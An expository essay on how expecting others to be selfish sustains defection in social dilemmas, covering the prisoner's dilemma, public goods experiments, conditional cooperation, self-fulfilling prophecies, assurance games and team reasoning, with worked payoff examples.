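# How Expecting Others to Be Selfish Sustains Defection

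## Social dilemmas and the role of expectations

In a social dilemma, each person gains by defecting whatever the others do, but everyone is worse off if all defect than if all cooperate. Cooperating means choosing what is better for the group over what is better for oneself, and defecting means the reverse. Common examples of defection are overfishing a shared stock and listening to public radio without helping to fund it. People's choices in these situations depend partly on what they expect of each other. Someone who would cooperate with cooperators may defect because he expects the others to be selfish. When the others see him defect, they have a reason to expect the same of him.

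Something like this happened in the first experiment of the kind, in January 1950, when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, had a pair of colleagues play the same two-choice game a hundred times for pennies. According to Stanford University's *The Flood-Dresher Experiment*, Player 1 began by expecting both of them to defect, while Player 2 saw the value of cooperating and started to do so. After about ten moves both were cooperating, but Player 1 was unhappy that his partner earned more and still defected at intervals. Player 2, who called him "the stinker" in his log, would then defect on the next move. Econlib (2013) identifies the player who was slow to cooperate as the economist Armen Alchian, and repeats a story that his opponent, a mathematician, asked what was the matter with him.

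The mistrust cost both players money. Roth (1993) reports in *On the Early History of Experimental Economics* that they earned 40 and 65 cents, when steady cooperation would have earned them 50 cents and a dollar. Player 1 cooperated 68 times and Player 2 78 times, and those counts fit the earnings only if both cooperated in 60 of the hundred rounds and both defected in 14. The example is still ambiguous, because Player 1 may have expected defection, but the payoffs also gave him a reason to defect whatever he expected.

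### The prisoner's dilemma

The game at RAND was an uneven version of what is now called the prisoner's dilemma. The name comes from a story by the mathematician Albert Tucker about two prisoners, each of whom can go free by confessing and giving evidence against the other. New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's dilemma* gives a common set of payoffs. When one player defects and the other cooperates, the defector gets the "temptation" payoff, T = 5, and the cooperator gets the "sucker's" payoff, S = 0. Two cooperators each get the "reward", R = 3, and two defectors each get the "punishment", P = 1.

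| One player's payoff | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| He cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| He defects | 5 | 1 |

Suppose a player cares only about his own payoff. If the other player cooperates, he gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the other player defects, he gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better in both cases, so game theorists call it the dominant choice. The other player can reason the same way, so both defect and get 1 each, though both could have had 3. The result is the same for any payoffs with T > R > P > S, where T is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator (5 here), R for mutual cooperation (3), P for mutual defection (1) and S for cooperating with a defector (0).

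This argument requires only that each player know his own payoffs, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out. He need not know what the other wants or will do. If he thinks the other will cooperate with probability p, cooperating earns him 3p on average and defecting earns 1 + 4p. Defecting therefore earns 1 + p more, which is positive for every p and grows as p grows. So trust gives a purely selfish player no reason to cooperate, and the more he trusts the other, the more he expects to gain by defecting.

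Repetition complicates this because even a selfish player has to consider whether defecting now will make the other player less cooperative later. The mathematician John Nash, whose comments Roth reprints, objected that Flood and Dresher had in effect made their players play one long game, in which players can respond to earlier moves. He suggested rotating the players and withholding the results until the end. Later experimenters adopted at least the rotation, often reshuffling groups after every round, so that strategic cooperation would not be mistaken for good will.

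### The public goods game

Much of the research on expectations uses a version of the dilemma for groups. In a public goods game each member keeps tokens or pays them into a common pot, which the experimenter multiplies and shares equally. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, used groups of four, gave each member 20 tokens, and returned 0.4 tokens to every member for each token in the pot. A member who pays in g tokens therefore earns

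20 − g + 0.4 × (the sum of all four contributions).

Four players each start with 20 tokens. A token is worth 1 to a player who keeps it, but if he contributes it to the pot, it is worth 0.4 to each of the four, or 1.6 in total. If all four contribute everything, the pot holds 80 tokens and each player gets 32. If nobody contributes, each is left with 20. If three contribute everything and the fourth keeps his tokens, the three get 24 each and the fourth gets 44, the 20 he kept plus 24 from the pot.

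| How many of the other three pay in all 20 | He pays in 20 | He keeps his 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32 | 44 |
| 2 | 24 | 36 |
| 1 | 16 | 28 |
| 0 | 8 | 20 |

Contributing costs the player 12 tokens in every row, so here too, if he cares only about his own earnings, he doesn't need to predict what the others will do.

Someone who would like the group to do well sees the left-hand column differently. If two others also contribute, he ends up with 24, which still beats the 20 he would get if everyone held back. If only one other does, he gets 16, and if he contributes alone, he gets 8 while each of the others gets 28. Fehr and Gächter, in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, suggest that many people have "a strong aversion" to being the sucker. They base this only on casual evidence and daily experience, but it does point to where a forecast of what others will do could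 begin to matter. Contributing costs the same 12 tokens whatever the others do, so anyone who contributes more when he expects more from the others must be responding to something besides his own income.

### Free riders and conditional cooperators

A free rider contributes nothing, regardless of what others contribute. A conditional cooperator cooperates if he expects enough others to do so, and otherwise defects. A person's threshold belief is the lowest probability of cooperation by others at which he prefers to cooperate. This threshold differs between people.

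Because a single contribution does not reveal which sort of person made it, Fischbacher and Gächter asked each of their 140 students in Zurich to fill in a table stating how much they would contribute if the other three group members contributed an average of 0 tokens, 1 token, 2 tokens, and so on up to 20. Economists call this the strategy method. According to the instructions in Fischbacher and Gächter's *Web Appendix for “Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding”*, the throw of a four-sided die picked one member of each group, whose table then determined their actual contribution. The experiment did not start until every participant had answered ten control questions correctly, which makes it hard to attribute the results to misunderstanding of the game.

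On this measure 55 percent were conditional cooperators and 23 percent free riders. Another 12 percent raised their contributions as others did, up to a point, and then gave less, and the remaining 10 percent fitted no category. *Are People Conditionally Cooperative?*, an earlier experiment by Fischbacher, Gaechter and Fehr using the same method, found free riding in about a third of the schedules and conditional cooperation in half. The shares evidently vary between samples, but conditional cooperators outnumbered free riders in both of these.

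Group orientation, a person's readiness to choose based on what is good for the group and not only for themselves, partly explains why anyone would give up 12 tokens at all. *The psychology of social dilemmas* (Van Lange, Joireman and colleagues, 2013) reviews several possible motives for cooperating, including concern for the group's total, concern for other individuals and a liking for equal outcomes. It also describes the "goal-expectation" theory, which the psychologists Dean Pruitt and Melvin Kimmel drew in 1977 from twenty years of experimental games. According to the theory, cooperation requires both the goal of cooperating and the expectation that others will cooperate too.

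Group orientation can give people the goal of cooperating, but it does not determine whether they expect others to cooperate. A group-oriented member who is sure that the others will contribute nothing may well contribute nothing either, and an observer who sees only the contributions could not then distinguish that member from a free rider.

### What people expect of each other

A player may have beliefs about what the others will do, what motivates them, and what they expect of him. These beliefs often go together, but a player can hold one without the others, and experiments do not always measure the one that a theory is about.

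Expectations about what others will do are the easiest to measure. In the repeated part of the Zurich experiment, participants guessed the average contribution of the other three members and earned 3 points for an exact guess, 2 if they were one token off and 1 if they were two off. However, researchers cannot tell from a guess of zero why a participant expects the others to keep their tokens. The participant may think the other three are free riders, or that they are conditional cooperators who have given up on each other. The difference matters when someone tries to increase cooperation, because a generous first move might win over disheartened cooperators but would be wasted on free riders.

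A pessimistic expectation is the belief that others' only motive is self-interest, and it may be accurate or mistaken. The political scientist Edward Banfield thought a whole community lived by this belief. He and his wife Laura spent nine months in a poor southern Italian village in the 1950s, and he traced its poverty to a rule that R Street Institute's *How an idyllic Italian village was crippled by family-centrism* quotes from his book: pursue the short-run advantage of one's own family, and "assume that all others will do likewise." To someone who assumes this about others, putting their own family first seems prudent. Banfield's account is contested, and Ferragina, who revisited the thesis, cites a published set of criticisms. The account is better read as a clear statement of the idea than as proof that the villagers' expectations made them poor.

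Of the beliefs that matter in a social dilemma, people most easily overlook the one about what others expect of them. *Making democracy work* (Putnam, 1994) illustrates the role of this belief with David Hume's example of two farmers who could help each other with the harvest. Neither wishes the other harm, and each would help if he could count on help in return. But neither can bind himself to return the help, and each knows this of the other. The first farmer may be sure that his neighbour is decent and still hold back, because a decent man who expects to be let down will not help either. He must trust his neighbour and also believe that his neighbour trusts him, or the corn will go unharvested.

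Mistrust can also affect people's behavior more directly. In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, Biggs (2011) cites an experiment by Michael Bacharach and colleagues in which people who believed that others mistrusted them were less likely to behave in a trustworthy way. Biggs finds this a little puzzling, since one might expect them to try to prove the doubters wrong.

### When an expectation makes itself true

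In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1948) named the general pattern. He described a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false definition of a situation that leads to new behaviour that makes it come true. His example was an invented bank that was sound until its depositors heard a rumour that it was not. They rushed to withdraw their money, which ruined the bank.

Merton's main concern was racial discrimination, and one of his examples is close to a social dilemma. White unionists kept Black workers out of their unions, saying they were strikebreakers. After the First World War, thousands of Black workers, shut out of the unions and many ordinary jobs, went to work for employers whose staff were on strike. The unionists took this as confirmation of their opinion. Yet Merton reports that this strikebreaking virtually disappeared in industries where the unions later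 admitted Black workers.

An expectation is self-fulfilling only if it changes behaviour and the changed behaviour then makes the expectation true. Biggs tests for this by asking whether a different initial belief would have led to a different outcome. A free rider's pessimism fails the first condition, because he would have kept his 20 tokens whatever he believed. A conditional cooperator's pessimism meets it, because he would have contributed if he had expected better of the others. It meets the second condition only if the others would otherwise have cooperated and his behaviour can influence theirs. In a repeated game, they can see that he has held back and respond. In a single round with simultaneous choices, they see nothing until the round is over, so one person's pessimism cannot change what they do. Pessimism can still prevent cooperation in such a game if all four players share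 it, because each then acts on his own expectation and makes the other three right.

Merton required the belief to be false at the outset. This condition is hard to apply to predictions about conditional cooperators, because there may be no fact about what they would do apart from what they expect. Biggs proposes calling such beliefs "false or arbitrary", where arbitrary means that a different belief would have created a different reality. He also requires that at least some of those involved misunderstand the process. British drivers keep to the left because they expect other drivers to, but they know that this is the reason, so Biggs counts it as a convention rather than a self-fulfilling prophecy. A group in which everyone defects meets his definition if its members see the empty pot and conclude that the others were selfish all along.

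A false belief can persist without being a self-fulfilling prophecy. A player who expects nothing from his three companions may keep his tokens while all three contribute everything. He then earns 44, and since he could have got only 20 by himself, he can see from the payout that his forecast was wrong. He may still keep his low opinion of them by deciding that they were confused or wanted to look good, but his belief has not made anyone selfish. For Biggs, this is only confirmation bias, because a prophecy fulfils itself only if other people become what the believer expected.

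People can easily see a self-fulfilling prophecy where there is none, so the mechanism can be real and still account for few of the cases attributed to it. Max Planck Society's *Negative image of people produces selfish actions* (2011) applies the term to a finding from public goods games that people who expect others to act selfishly encounter uncooperative behaviour more often. That finding alone doesn't show that their expectations cause the behaviour, since it would also hold if they were judging the other players accurately. Merton's bank example has a similar problem. Historical studies reviewed by Biggs suggest that runs forced some sound American banks to suspend withdrawals, but there is little evidence that runs often caused solvent banks to fail. The banks that collapsed in the 1930s already differed from those that survived.

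Even when the prophecy fulfils itself, it makes only part of the pessimist's belief true. If four conditional cooperators each believe that the other three care only about themselves, all four keep their tokens and go home with 20 each instead of 32. Each correctly predicted what the others would do but misjudged their motives, and none of them can learn this from the result. Merton called this kind of confirmation "a reign of error", because the prophet can point to the actual course of events as proof that he was right from the beginning.

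## When expecting defection makes defection the best reply

A selfish player in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma defects whatever he expects his partner to do, so expectations can matter only to someone who cares about more than his own payoff or who will meet the same partner again. The monetary payoffs for such people are still those of a prisoner's dilemma, but what they want from the outcome makes it a different game.

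The economist Amartya Sen described this other game in 1967, while asking how much a society should save and invest. *Isolation, Assurance and Rules* (Hammond, 2008) explains that Sen compared two situations. In the "isolation paradox", a prisoner's dilemma with many players, each player prefers to defect whatever the rest do. In the "assurance problem", each player prefers to cooperate if everyone else cooperates, but to defect if anyone else defects.

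Universal defection is an equilibrium in both situations, meaning that no player would gain by changing only his own choice. In the assurance problem, universal cooperation is also an equilibrium, and everyone prefers it. Each player there will cooperate without being bribed or forced if he is confident enough that the others will too. Hammond points out that without this confidence, a player's best reply is again to defect.

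In a large group, that can take a lot of confidence in each person. Suppose a player thinks each of the others has an independent 80 percent chance of cooperating. With three others, the chance that all of them cooperate is about 51 percent. With twenty others, it is about 1 percent, even though his confidence in each person is the same.

Economists now use "assurance game" more loosely for any game in which cooperating is best if the other player cooperates and defecting is best if the other defects. The players can't work out from the payoffs alone whether to expect mutual cooperation or mutual defection. Some theorists think people solve this problem by team reasoning, which means asking "what should we do?", but a player who reasons only about his own best reply has to predict what the other will do.

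### The threshold belief

How good the forecast must be depends on what the player stands to lose. Suppose he feels guilty about defecting on a cooperator, but not about defecting on a defector, and the guilt is as bad for him as losing g points. With the payoffs used earlier (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0) and g = 3, exploiting a cooperator is worth 2 to him, less than the 3 he gets from mutual cooperation, so the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game.

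| What the outcome is worth to him | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| He cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| He defects | 5 − 3 = 2 | 1 |

If he thinks the other player will cooperate with probability p, cooperating is worth 3p to him on average. Defecting is worth 2p + 1 × (1 − p), which is 1 + p. Cooperating is at least as good when 3p ≥ 1 + p, so his threshold belief is 1/2.

The same steps work for any payoffs. Against a cooperator, he gains g − (T − R) by cooperating, the amount by which his guilt exceeds the temptation to defect. Against a defector, he loses P − S by cooperating. He therefore cooperates when p × (g − (T − R)) is at least (1 − p) × (P − S), which gives

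p ≥ (P − S) / ((P − S) + (g − (T − R))).

This holds only if g is greater than T − R. A player whose guilt is worth less than the 2 points he gains by exploiting a cooperator defects even if he is certain that the other will cooperate, so he makes the same choices as a selfish player. A player whose guilt is worth 2.25 points cooperates once he is 80 percent sure that the other will, and one whose guilt is worth 4 points needs to be only one-third sure. The threshold never falls to zero, however guilty a player would feel, because he feels guilty only about exploiting cooperators. People who cooperate even with known defectors must have some other motive.

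Someone's threshold can also rise without any change in his character. If S were −3 instead of 0, cooperating with a defector would leave him 4 points worse off than defecting, rather than 1. With guilt still at 3, his threshold would rise from 1/2 to 4/5, so a player who was 60 percent confident that the other would cooperate would switch from cooperating to defecting. An observer might think he had become greedier, but he would have switched because he had more to lose if the other defected.

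### One population, two outcomes

Imagine a large population whose members are paired at random to play this game once. Ten percent always cooperate, 20 percent never do, and the remaining 70 percent have a threshold of 1/2. If everyone expects 10 percent of people to cooperate, the 70 percent defect, so only 10 percent cooperate. If everyone expects 80 percent to cooperate, the 70 percent cooperate too, so 80 percent do in total. The people and the payoffs are the same in both cases, and both expectations are correct.

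With the payoffs above, people earn an average of 1.29 points when 10 percent cooperate and 2.76 when 80 percent do. In the low-cooperation population, someone who predicts that a stranger will defect is usually right, and thinking harder or gathering more data on how people behave would not improve his prediction. But if he also believes that the 90 percent who defect are selfish, he is wrong about seven out of nine of them.

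He also can't improve matters by himself. If he cooperates while 10 percent of the others do, he earns 0.3 points on average, compared with 1.4 for defecting. With a guilt of 3, defecting is still worth 1.1 to him. A moderate improvement in everyone's expectations wouldn't be enough either. If people came to expect 40 percent cooperation, the 70 percent would still defect, and actual cooperation would stay at 10 percent. Expectations have to reach 50 percent before behavior changes, and cooperation then rises to 80 percent.

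Whether both outcomes are possible depends on the mix of people in the population. If 60 percent were free riders and 30 percent were conditional cooperators, at most 40 percent would cooperate, which is below the threshold. Conditional cooperators who cooperated because they expected enough others to do so would be disappointed. If more than half the population always cooperated, conditional cooperators with accurate expectations would cooperate too, and only the good outcome would be possible.

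The spread of thresholds also matters, because two outcomes are possible only if enough people have similar thresholds. Suppose that the 70 percent have thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 1 instead of sharing a threshold of 1/2. If people expect 80 percent cooperation, 66 percent cooperate, and if they then expect 66 percent, about 56 percent do. If they keep revising their expectations, cooperation settles at one in three, as it also does from a pessimistic start. So a population can consist mostly of conditional cooperators and still have only one possible outcome, and cooperation may decline towards it gradually, as contributions do in repeated public goods games.

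### Why cooperate only with cooperators?

The threshold formula takes guilt as given, but guilt plausibly comes from a dislike of unfair outcomes. In *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, Fehr and Schmidt use this dislike to explain why people free ride in some experiments and cooperate stably in others. They show that if some people care about equity, the economic environment determines whether the fair or the selfish people's behavior prevails. In the population above, the environment is held constant and expectations alone determine which behavior prevails.

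Fallucchi, Fares and Manzoni (2025), in *What Drives Inaction on Climate Change?*, model a public goods game in which people can have two separate motives for giving. One is discomfort at giving less than the average they expect others to give, which grows with the square of the shortfall. The other is guilt at giving less than they think others expect from them, which grows in proportion to the shortfall. With either motive, people who expect little give little, and the expectation comes true.

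When guilt motivates cooperation, pessimism about what others expect can itself lead to defection. The player from earlier, whose guilt is worth 3 points, may feel that much only if he thinks the other is counting on him. If he thinks the other expects him to defect, his guilt might be worth only 1 point, less than the temptation of 2. He would then defect even if he were certain that the other was about to cooperate. Hume's two farmers face the same difficulty.

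With plain altruism, a player's best choice doesn't depend on what he expects others to do. Suppose he values each point another player gets at a fixed fraction of a point of his own. In the four-person public goods game described earlier, contributing all 20 tokens costs him 12 points and gives the other three a total of 24, whatever they contribute. He should always contribute if he values their gains at least half as much as his own, and never otherwise. This kind of altruism therefore cannot explain the conditional cooperators in the Zurich experiment.

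In the prisoner's dilemma, altruism can even reverse the effect of expectations. With the usual payoffs, a player who cooperates with a cooperator gets 2 points less than if he defected, and the other player gets 3 more. If he cooperates with a defector, he gets only 1 point less and the other gets 4 more. An altruist who values the other's points at half his own would therefore cooperate with a defector and defect on a cooperator, so the more he expected defection, the more willing he would be to cooperate. Few people seem to behave like this.

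Rabin (1993), in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*, used a similar argument for making people's concern for others depend on how they think others are treating them. In his version of the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 4X each, two defectors get X each, and a lone defector gets 6X while his partner gets nothing, where X sets the size of the stakes. If a player is simply altruistic and gives up 2X to give a cooperator 4X, he should also give up X to give a defector 5X. But Rabin thought it realistic that people cooperate when they expect cooperation and defect when they expect defection.

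Rabin measured a player's kindness by comparing what he gives the other player with the midpoint between the most and the least he could reasonably have given. In this game, cooperating has a kindness of +1/2 and defecting −1/2. A player's utility is his material payoff plus the other player's expected kindness × (1 + his own kindness). If he expects cooperation, he gets 4X + 3/4 from cooperating and 6X + 1/4 from defecting, so he cooperates as long as X is less than 1/4. If he expects defection, he gets X − 1/4 from defecting and −3/4 from cooperating, so he defects however small X is.

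Mutual defection is therefore always what Rabin calls a fairness equilibrium, while mutual cooperation is one only when the stakes are small. He warned that his units are arbitrary, so the figure of 1/4 can't be translated into a dollar amount. The model also gives a pessimist a second reason to defect. The player in the guilt example defects only to protect himself, while Rabin's player also wants to hurt someone who he believes is refusing to help him.

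A player's response also depends on why the other player cooperates. Rabin considers a variant in which the other player has no choice but to cooperate. The first player then owes him no gratitude and always defects. On this view, someone who dismisses all cooperation as forced could expect others to cooperate and still see no reason to do the same.

### Fear, temptation and doubt

Altruism with a fixed weight can produce both good and bad outcomes for some payoffs. Hashidate (2026), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, analyses a single prisoner's dilemma in which each player knows his own altruism but not the other's. The number of symmetric equilibria depends on whether fear of exploitation, P − S, is larger than temptation, T − R. With the payoffs used so far, fear is 1 and temptation is 2, so the model has one symmetric equilibrium. When fear is larger, expecting the other player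 to cooperate lowers the altruism a player needs in order to cooperate, so there can be two.

In Hashidate's example, T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −2. A player who cooperates with someone sure to defect loses 2 points and gives the other player 2, so he would do it only if he valued the other's points as highly as his own. If the other is sure to cooperate, he loses 1 point and gives 3, so he need only value the other's points one-third as highly as his own. Suppose that the weights people give to others' points are spread evenly between one-third and one, and that everybody knows this. Then practically nobody cooperates if all are sure that nobody will, and everybody cooperates if all are sure that everybody will.

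Both groups know how altruistic people are and differ only in what they expect others to do, which makes this a purer case than one in which pessimists underestimate other people's altruism. However, the bad equilibrium is fragile. If players expected just 10 percent of others to cooperate, about 14 percent would be altruistic enough to do so. If they expected 14 percent, 20 percent would cooperate, and so on up to full cooperation. Mutual pessimism therefore sustains itself in this example only if players expect no one to cooperate. In the population with a shared threshold of 1/2, by contrast, any expectation below 1/2 leads back to 10 percent cooperation.

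Hashidate also argues that a hopeful belief about others is not enough for cooperation if the player does not trust it. In this part of the model, cautious players start from their best guess about how altruistic others are, then give extra weight to the less altruistic possibilities. The less confident they are in the guess, the more weight they add. In one example, the best guess puts 64 percent of people above the level of altruism that favours cooperation. Mild doubt reduces this to 57 percent, stronger doubt to 36 percent and extreme doubt to about 1 percent. Once the figure drops below half, cooperation is no longer the more likely choice.

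The idea that doubt about others discourages cooperation seems right, since people who have been let down often say they "can't be sure" of others rather than that they expect the worst. But the derivation is weaker than the one for the two equilibria. Hashidate derives the result for games in which temptation outweighs fear, which have only one symmetric equilibrium, and uses a simplification that leaves out how the other player would respond. The derivation doesn't show that doubt can move a population from the good equilibrium to the bad one. Experimenters could test its prediction that, of two equally altruistic people who make the same forecast, the one who is surer of it will cooperate more.

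Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini (2016) provide better evidence that payoffs change choices and expectations together. In *Social surplus determines cooperation rates in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, 348 people in Santa Barbara each made a single choice, so nobody could learn from earlier rounds or build a reputation. The reward for mutual cooperation varied between sessions, while T stayed at $7, P at $2 and S at $1.

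| Reward for mutual cooperation | Share who cooperated | Threshold belief if guilt is worth $5 |
|---|---|---|
| $3 | 23% | 1/2 |
| $4 | 34% | 1/3 |
| $5 | 51% | 1/4 |
| $6 | 60% | 1/5 |

The last column applies the formula above and is only an illustration, because nobody measured these people's guilt. It gives one reason why cooperation might rise with the reward, since a smaller temptation lowers everyone's threshold and gives one to people who had none. After choosing, participants guessed what percentage of people had cooperated, with $3 for a guess within five percentage points. Their guesses were higher when the reward was higher, as were those of 199 other people who only read the instructions.

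In the experiment, cooperators also expected more cooperation than defectors did, as the threshold account predicts. But Charness and colleagues do not claim that these expectations caused the choices. People may have assumed that others were like themselves, or adjusted their guesses to justify what they had just done. Several other theories, including simple altruism, also predict more cooperation when the reward is higher.

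### Repeated play

Selfish players have a reason to care about expectations once they know they may meet again. Suppose each round has a 75 percent chance of being followed by another with the same partner, so a game lasts four rounds on average. Suppose also that each player either always defects or cooperates until the other defects and then defects for good. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player can expect these totals.

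| His expected total | Partner cooperates until he defects | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| He cooperates until the partner defects | 12 | 3 |
| He always defects | 8 | 4 |

Two cooperators each earn 3 points a round, or 12 over four expected rounds. A defector who meets a cooperator earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other three, for a total of 8, while the cooperator earns nothing in the first round and a total of 3 in the others. This is an assurance game, although both players care only about their own earnings. Cooperating earns a player 4 points more than defecting if his partner is cooperative and 1 point less if not, so it is the better choice if he thinks there is more than a one-in-five chance that his partner is cooperative.

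Like guilt in the single game, the prospect of future rounds can make cooperation the best reply for a player who trusts his partner enough. If the chance of another round is 90 percent, a selfish player needs to be only 6 percent sure that his partner will cooperate. If the chance is 60 percent, he needs to be 50 percent sure, and if it is 50 percent, he needs to be certain. Below 50 percent, he will defect even if he is certain. Real players have many more strategies than these two, such as forgiving a single defection, so the thresholds are at best a rough guide to how risky cooperation is.

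In *Beliefs and Cooperation*, Bernardo Huberman and Natalie Glance, two researchers at Xerox, modelled something similar in larger groups. Each member cares about his own long-run benefits but believes that others will tend to copy him. He also has what Huberman and Glance call bandwagon expectations: he thinks his example will influence others more when more people are already cooperating, and less when the group is bigger. He therefore cooperates only if he sees enough others doing so.

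In one numerical example, each cooperator gives up 1 unit and creates 2.5 units of benefit, which the group shares. Groups of fewer than about 10 always end up cooperating, and groups of more than 77 always end up defecting. Groups in between can settle on either. In a group of 40, members cooperate if they think more than half are already cooperating and otherwise defect, so the outcome depends on how many cooperate at the start.

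A group can escape mutual defection because members sometimes misjudge how many others are cooperating. If enough of them make the same mistake at once, the rest follow and the group quickly switches to cooperation. The expected wait for this switch grows exponentially with group size, so a large group may be stuck for a very long time with an outcome that is worse for all its members. These results assume that people believe their own choices influence what others do. Huberman and Glance support this assumption partly with a voting experiment, in which many people treated their own choice as a sign of what others would choose, even though it could not affect them.

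Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) tested the two-strategy threshold more directly in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*. They pooled data from 15 papers in which 2,415 people played prisoner's dilemmas, most of which ended at random. They compared first-round choices, made before players had seen how their current partner would act, between treatments in which the threshold belief was below about one-half and treatments in which it was higher or cooperation could never be worthwhile.

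| Share cooperating in the first round | Threshold of one-half or less | Higher threshold, or none |
|---|---|---|
| First game | 54% | 36% |
| Seventh game | 56% | 16% |
| Fifteenth game | 63% | 20% |

The threshold clearly helps to predict behaviour, especially once people have some experience. But 56 percent is far from everyone, and cooperation varies widely among treatments on the favourable side of the line. Two of these treatments had an 87.5 percent chance of another round. In one, the payoffs put the threshold at about 5 percent, and 86 percent of players cooperated at the start of the seventh game. In the other, players lost much more by cooperating with a defector, the threshold was 35 percent, and only about a third cooperated. Dal Bó and Fréchette conclude that cooperation becomes common only where a player with serious doubts about his partner would still do better by cooperating.

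These comparisons are indirect evidence that expectations matter, because they vary the payoffs and the chance of another round, not the expectations themselves. They are more persuasive because people cooperated less when the loss from cooperating with a defector was larger. That loss doesn't affect whether mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium, and a player who was certain that his partner would cooperate could ignore it. But it would matter to players who were unsure of each other, so the result is what one would expect if they were. None of these players could talk before choosing. For players who can communicate, Andres (2024), in *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication*, derives a different threshold for the chance of another round and finds that it helps predict when they cooperate.

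## Reasoning as a member of a group, and doubting that others do

A player looking for his best reply in an assurance game has to predict what the other player will do. The Hi-Lo game shows how little this reasoning can settle, even when neither player has anything to fear from the other. In this game, two players each choose High or Low without talking. They get 2 each if both choose High, 1 each if both choose Low, and nothing if they choose differently.

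Colman and Gold (2017), in *Team reasoning*, repeat an example in which two neighbours enter a burning building from different sides. Two children are in one room and a third is in another. The neighbours have time to reach only one room, and a rescue succeeds only if both go to the same one. The room with two children seems the obvious choice, and in experiments on Hi-Lo games, which have the same structure, almost everyone chooses High, the equivalent of that room.

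Yet a player who looks for his best reply has trouble justifying this choice. Suppose he thinks the other will choose High with probability p. High then earns him 2p on average and Low earns 1 − p, so he should choose High if p is above one-third. But he can't work out p from the payoffs, because the other player has a reason to choose High only if he expects the first to choose it, and the same is true of the first.

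Colman and Gold argue that a player can't escape the circle by assuming the other is equally likely to choose High or Low. Under that assumption, High earns 1 on average and Low only 1/2, so the player should choose High. But the other player could reason the same way and would then be certain to choose High, which contradicts the assumption.

Caring about the other player doesn't help, because each outcome pays both players the same. *Collective rationality in interactive decisions* (Colman, Pulford and Rose, 2008) shows that someone who gives 60 percent of the weight to his own payoff and 40 percent to the other player's still faces payoffs of 2, 1 and 0.

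In team reasoning, the player instead asks "what should we do?" and ranks the four combinations of choices by how good they are for the pair. The best is for both to choose High, so he does his part by choosing High. He can work this out without predicting the other player's choice.

A player who reasons as a member of a group has to believe that the other player is reasoning in the same way. Gold (2014), in *Team Reasoning, Framing and Cooperation*, explains that the argument works if both players identify with the group and this is common knowledge (each knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on). The same reasoning leads to cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, where the players' combined payoff is highest if both cooperate. But a partner who asks "what should I do?" will defect in that game. A player who wants to do his part therefore has to wonder how his partner is thinking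 about the game, as well as how kind or selfish his partner is.

### Bacharach's calculation

The economist Michael Bacharach built this doubt into his theory. He thought that psychology, rather than choice, determines whether someone sees a game as "my" problem or "our" problem. Each player sees it as "our" problem with probability ω (omega). A player who sees it this way looks for the plan that is best for the group, allowing for the chance that the other player doesn't. Bacharach assumed that people who think as "we" know ω because they have a sense of how likely others are to think the same way. In the prisoner's dilemma, players who think as "I" defect.

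Take a prisoner's dilemma with T = 3, R = 2, P = 1 and S = −2, and suppose that the group's goal is to maximise the average of the two payoffs. The average is 2 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect, and 1/2 if only one cooperates. If everyone who identifies with the group is to cooperate, both players do so with probability ω², exactly one does with probability 2ω(1 − ω), and neither does with probability (1 − ω)². The expected average is

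2ω² + 1/2 × 2ω(1 − ω) + (1 − ω)² = 1 + 2ω² − ω.

If the plan is to defect, the average is always 1. Cooperating is therefore the better plan only if 2ω² is greater than ω, that is, if ω is above 1/2. A plan in which only one of the two is supposed to cooperate averages 1 − ω/2, so it is never the best.

| Chance that a player identifies with the group (ω) | Average payoff if members cooperate | Average payoff if members defect | What a cooperating member can expect for himself |
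|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.92 | 1 | −0.4 |
| 0.6 | 1.12 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 1.48 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

With the payoffs used earlier (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0), the plan to cooperate gives an average of 1 + 3ω − ω², which is more than 1 for any positive ω. A lone cooperator lowers the pair's total from 2 to 1 in the first game but raises it from 2 to 5 in the second, which is why the results differ. Gold and Colman (2018), in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, point out that a team reasoner would cooperate in the second game even if he were certain that his partner would not, and would get nothing himself.

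### Sugden's demand for assurance

The economist Robert Sugden, whose theory Gold compares with Bacharach's, objects to this kind of sacrifice. He holds that people use team reasoning to cooperate for mutual advantage, and that it should not leave any of them worse off. When ω is 0.6, cooperating is the better plan for the group, but a member who cooperates can expect only 0.4 points, as the last column of the table shows. He could guarantee himself 1 by defecting. The average across all players is above 1 only because those who don't identify with the group can expect 2.2. A member who cooperates can expect more than 1 only when ω is above 3/4.

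In Sugden's theory, a member acts on team reasoning only if he has reason to believe that the others identify with the group, accept its goal, and will act on team reasoning given the same assurance. Public commitments or repeated experience of how people behave can provide this assurance. Gold and Colman suggest that Sugden's players need ω to equal 1. This makes the two theories easy to compare, but it is a simplification, because experience can give someone good reason to trust strangers without making him certain of them.

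| Chance that the other player identifies with the group | Bacharach, payoffs 3, 2, 1, −2 | Bacharach, payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0 | Sugden, either game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Defect | Cooperate | Defect |
| 80% | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect |
| 100%, and both know it | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |

Sugden's theory leaves much more room for self-justifying refusals to cooperate. If the members of a group all identify with it and would gladly do their part, but have no assurance that the others will do theirs, they all defect. Each then sees the others defect and has even less reason to rely on them. As with Hume's two farmers, a member may hold back only because he suspects that the others doubt him.

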